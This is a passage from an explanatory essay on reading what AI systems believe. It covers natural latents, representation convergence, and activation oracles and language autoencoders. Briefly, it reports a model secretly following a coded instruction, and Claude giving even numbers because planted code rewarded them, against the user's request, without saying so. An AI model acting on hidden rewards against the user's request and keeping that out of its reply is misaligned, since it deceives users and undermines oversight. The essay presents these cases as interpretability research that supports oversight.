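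They assume that a correct translation exists, and they consider only questions with clear answers. The assumption is reasonable if the system had to work out that the diamond was stolen in order to predict the footage. But suppose the thief made the swap years ago, and the fake looks just like the diamond in any light. The system could then predict every video perfectly without any internal state that depended on whether the stone was real. It would have no belief on the matter, just as Nora has none about whether whales are mammals, and an honest reporter should say so.

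### Alice, Bob and the trick coin

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, state conditions under which a translation is guaranteed to exist. Alice and Bob each have a model of two observations, X₁ and X₂, and they assign the same probability to every combination of results. But they may explain the observations by different latent variables, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob. A latent variable Λ can meet two conditions:

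- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Once we know Λ, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. We can work out Λ from either observation alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable that meets both conditions "natural". Temperature is roughly natural for two separate portions of a gas at equilibrium in a container. We can measure it in either portion, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about one portion by examining the other.

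Their theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree about the observations and that both of their latent variables meet the mediation condition. Then:

Λᴮ is certain to determine Λᴬ, whichever such variable Bob uses, if and only if Λᴬ is natural.

Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, and X₁ and X₂ are the results of two tosses. Alice's latent variable is which coin it is. This meets the mediation condition, because once she knows the coin, she learns nothing new from either toss. It also meets the redundancy condition, because she can identify the coin from one toss.

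Bob has never thought about two-headed coins. He classifies coins by which of twelve workshops made them, and this explains the tosses equally well. If workshop 7 made both two-headed and two-tailed coins, someone who knew only that a coin came from there would be unsure how the first toss would land, but certain that the second would match it. The first toss would then give them information about the second, which mediation rules out. So each workshop makes only one sort of coin, and Alice can write a dictionary that translates each workshop into "two heads" or "two tails", even if Bob's concepts are finer than hers.

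### When a condition fails

Now suppose the coin is merely biased. It lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal probability, and Alice's latent variable is which of these two biases it has. Mediation still holds, but redundancy fails, because one toss gives only partial evidence of the bias.

Bob can now use the result of the first toss as his latent variable. This trivially meets the mediation condition, since once we know the first toss, we can't learn anything further from it. His predictions match Alice's exactly. After a head, for example, both expect another head with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. But his variable doesn't determine which coin it is, and anyone who used it to guess Alice's variable would be wrong 10% of the time, so there is no exact translation between the two.

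We can bring the example closer to redundancy by letting each observation be a batch of tosses. Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair toss. In the formula below, H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) is the uncertainty about Alice's variable that remains once we know Bob's:

H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) ≤ ε(mediation) + 2 × ε(redundancy)

The mediation error is how many bits one observation still tells us about the other when we know Λᴮ. The redundancy error is how uncertain we remain about Λᴬ after seeing only one of the observations. For the biased coin, Alice starts with one bit of uncertainty, and the figures are:

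| Tosses in each batch | Redundancy error (bits) | Most uncertainty that can remain (bits) | Wrong guesses if Bob's variable is the first batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.469 | 0.938 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.138 | 0.275 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.043 | 0.086 | 0.9% |
| 11 | 0.0015 | 0.003 | 0.03% |

With one toss in each batch, the guarantee is nearly worthless, but with eleven it is nearly exact.

In Wentworth and Lorell's own example, the coin can have any bias and is tossed in two batches of 1,000. The variable to translate is whether the first batch had more heads or more tails. The redundancy error is about 0.058 bits, so at most about 0.12 bits can remain. Nearly all of the error comes from coins close to fair, for which the two batches may well have different majorities. Ordinary concepts with borderline cases may also translate well except near the border.

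The guarantee also depends on mediation. Suppose Bob has no latent variable for the trick coin and only remembers the rule that the second toss matches the first. He predicts perfectly, but the mediation error is a full bit, so the formula guarantees nothing, and he has no variable that would reveal Alice's answer. A network that relied on many local rules might be in the same position.

If Alice's variable fails to mediate, translation works in only one direction. Suppose the trick coins are either gold or silver, each toss shows which, and Alice thinks only about the metal. Bob's variable still determines the metal, because it explains everything the two tosses have in common, including the metal. But what he knows about heads and tails can't be translated into her terms. A report in her terms, such as "Bob believes that the coin is gold", would be true but would not help anyone predict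 how he will bet.

### Back to the vault

If we are Alice and the vault's system is Bob, the diamond's presence has to be natural over two observations that we both predict. We could try the camera's footage and the reading from a scale under the pedestal. On an ordinary day, either one shows that the diamond is there. But neither would distinguish the diamond from a perfect fake of the same weight, so redundancy fails in the case where we most need the reporter.

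We could choose better observations, such as microscope images of two different parts of the stone. But the system learned to predict only what a camera shows, so it may not predict what a microscope would show. It might also predict the results of tricks that we don't understand, and then our predictions of the observations would no longer match its predictions.

Even if every condition holds, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, which may be very long. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that Alice and Bob would still have to find out which of their words stand for which variables. Othello-GPT's "mine" and "yours" were easy to convert into colours because the rule is short and someone thought of it. In the vault example, training might produce the human simulator even if a direct translator exists.

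### Do networks come to represent things alike?

Natural latents don't always exist, and usually exist only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell still expect many kinds of system to use them where they exist. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains what two observations have in common, so a system with limited capacity benefits from finding it. Researchers have looked for this agreement between systems by comparing the activations of different networks, but these comparisons are indirect evidence because they don't test mediation or redundancy.

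In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which networks' representations become more alike as the networks become more capable, even if one learned from pictures and another from text. One test uses about a thousand pictures with captions. For each picture, researchers list the ten others that a vision network represents most similarly. They then list the ten captions that a language model represents most similarly to that picture's caption, and count how many picture-caption pairs appear on both lists. For unrelated networks, the lists would overlap by about 1% on average.

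*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", though it says there is no consensus on what networks are converging to. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, are more cautious. They showed that some similarity scores rise just because bigger networks have more activations and more layers to compare. To correct for this, they measured how much similarity remained when they shuffled the captions. The correlation between similarity and the language model's ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a measure that compares all the pictures at once, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour test. They conclude that better networks are increasingly alike in which things they place close together, but not in how far apart they place things.

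The correction may be partly responsible for the drop. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the correction turned a strong upward trend in one family of language models (0.68) into a downward one (−0.85). The trend reversed in comparisons of the best-matching layers, but not in comparisons of fixed layers. Shi and colleagues therefore consider overall convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that networks also agree on a web of links joining all the examples, which would go beyond agreement on close neighbours. But according to Shi and colleagues, about 88% of the shared links just join an example to its nearest neighbour.

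Some of the best evidence for convergence comes from chemistry. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some models received a molecule as a string of letters and others as the positions of its atoms, yet their representations were clearly related. The better a model predicted the energy of materials, the more its representations resembled those of the best model. However, when given structures very unlike their training data, nearly all the models produced similar representations that contained little information. Two models can therefore have similar representations because neither has learned to distinguish between the structures it is given.

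*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because it found that language models were more alike before training (similarity 0.864) than after it (0.612). Some of the resemblance therefore comes from their shared design. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that networks may converge on the same misleading correlation, and that we need a theory of what determines the content of their representations before we can rule this out.

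Two sets of concepts can also agree about nearest neighbours and still differ in the way that makes belief reports go wrong. Nora and her teacher would both say that a whale is most like a dolphin, but they disagree about which animals count as fish. A list of each animal's nearest neighbours doesn't show that disagreement.

### Cats, rats and meows

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, compared 77 language models with people. Each model answered about 35,000 questions about which of two objects is more similar to a third, drawn from a set of 128 objects such as a lion, a banjo and a car. The researchers used each model's answers to place the objects in a 30-dimensional space, with similar objects close together. This method doesn't require activations, so they could give models much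 the same task as people. They then rotated and rescaled each model's space to fit one based on 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people, and measured how much of the variation in the human space the fitted space explained.

Models trained further to follow instructions matched people significantly better than models without that training, while the number of weights mattered little. This makes it less likely that models will become human-like in this respect just by getting bigger. The measure is better for comparing models than for judging how human-like any one of them is, because rotating one set of points in 30 dimensions would produce some fit even between random sets.

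An average can also hide a consistent difference. In a few examples in *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025), people seemed to match words by association, pairing "cat" with "meow", while models matched them by type, pairing "cat" with "rat". The paper presents this only as a possibility. If it is right, people and models may share the same concept of a cat but differ on what "similar" means. In a related contrast from *The Grounding Gap* (2026), models reached 78.4% of the highest agreement one could expect from people when they rated words on scales the researchers supplied, but only 31.8% when they listed properties of the same words freely. Models apparently use some human distinctions only when asked to.

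### Putting activations into words

Some recent systems try to do the translator's job directly. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions in English about another model's activations. In training, the oracle answered questions about the other model's instructions, answered yes-or-no questions about texts, and predicted the words just before or after the ones that had produced the activations. The researchers then tested it on information that was not written in the text:

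| What the oracle had to find | Oracle | Best earlier method using activations |
|---|---|---|
| A coded instruction that a model was secretly following | 59% | 52% |
| A secret word that a model hinted at but never said | 21% | 4% |

In another test, they trained models on facts about invented people, then gave the oracle the activations for a sentence containing only a person's name and asked it for facts such as that person's favourite food. Oracles for three openly available models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without the training, and one for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. This is some evidence that oracles can do more than reconstruct the text. But the accuracy is low, and Karvonen and colleagues note that an oracle often gives an answer even when it is unsure.

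The researchers knew the right answers to their training questions, so an oracle shares the weakness of the reporter in the vault and could learn to say what a well-informed person would expect the activations to contain. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that one can solve existing tests of such systems from the conversation alone, and that the systems often report their own knowledge instead of the other model's. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) also describes blind spots for particular concepts, which an oracle may fail to name even when the activations contain them.

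Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided the need for right answers. They trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They measured success by:

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean)

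A perfect copy would score 1. After learning from summaries of texts, the systems started at 0.3–0.4 and eventually reached 0.6–0.8. The descriptions also became more informative, although accuracy on one set of classification questions about Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%. Translating a description into French lowered the score only slightly, so the two models were probably not relying on a private code.

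A high score doesn't guarantee that a description is true. The descriptions usually got the general theme right but often contained false details, such as a Korean chronicle that the text did not mention. The rebuilding model also starts as a copy of the studied model's early layers, so a description that merely restated the text might help it recreate the activation without revealing anything about what the studied model believed. The missing 20–40% might be noise, a failure of training, or content that no English phrase expresses.

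Changing the descriptions gives better evidence. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. According to the descriptions, its activations represented even numbers as rewarded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, rebuilt the activations from them and shifted Claude's own activations by the difference. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention giving an odd answer, so it probably changed what Claude took the code to mean. A simpler edit, replacing the planned rhyme "rabbit" with "mouse", worked about half the time.

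Oracles are more reliable when we can list the possible answers. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) had four oracles look for a secret word and compared five ways of estimating the oracles' confidence. Scoring each word on a list of candidates gave the highest accuracy with all four, and the scores were also the best guide to which answers were right. This method would suit the vault, where we can list the possibilities: the diamond is there, it is gone, or a fake is in its place. It would not help with AlphaZero's plan for the bishop, because nobody could put the right answer on the list.
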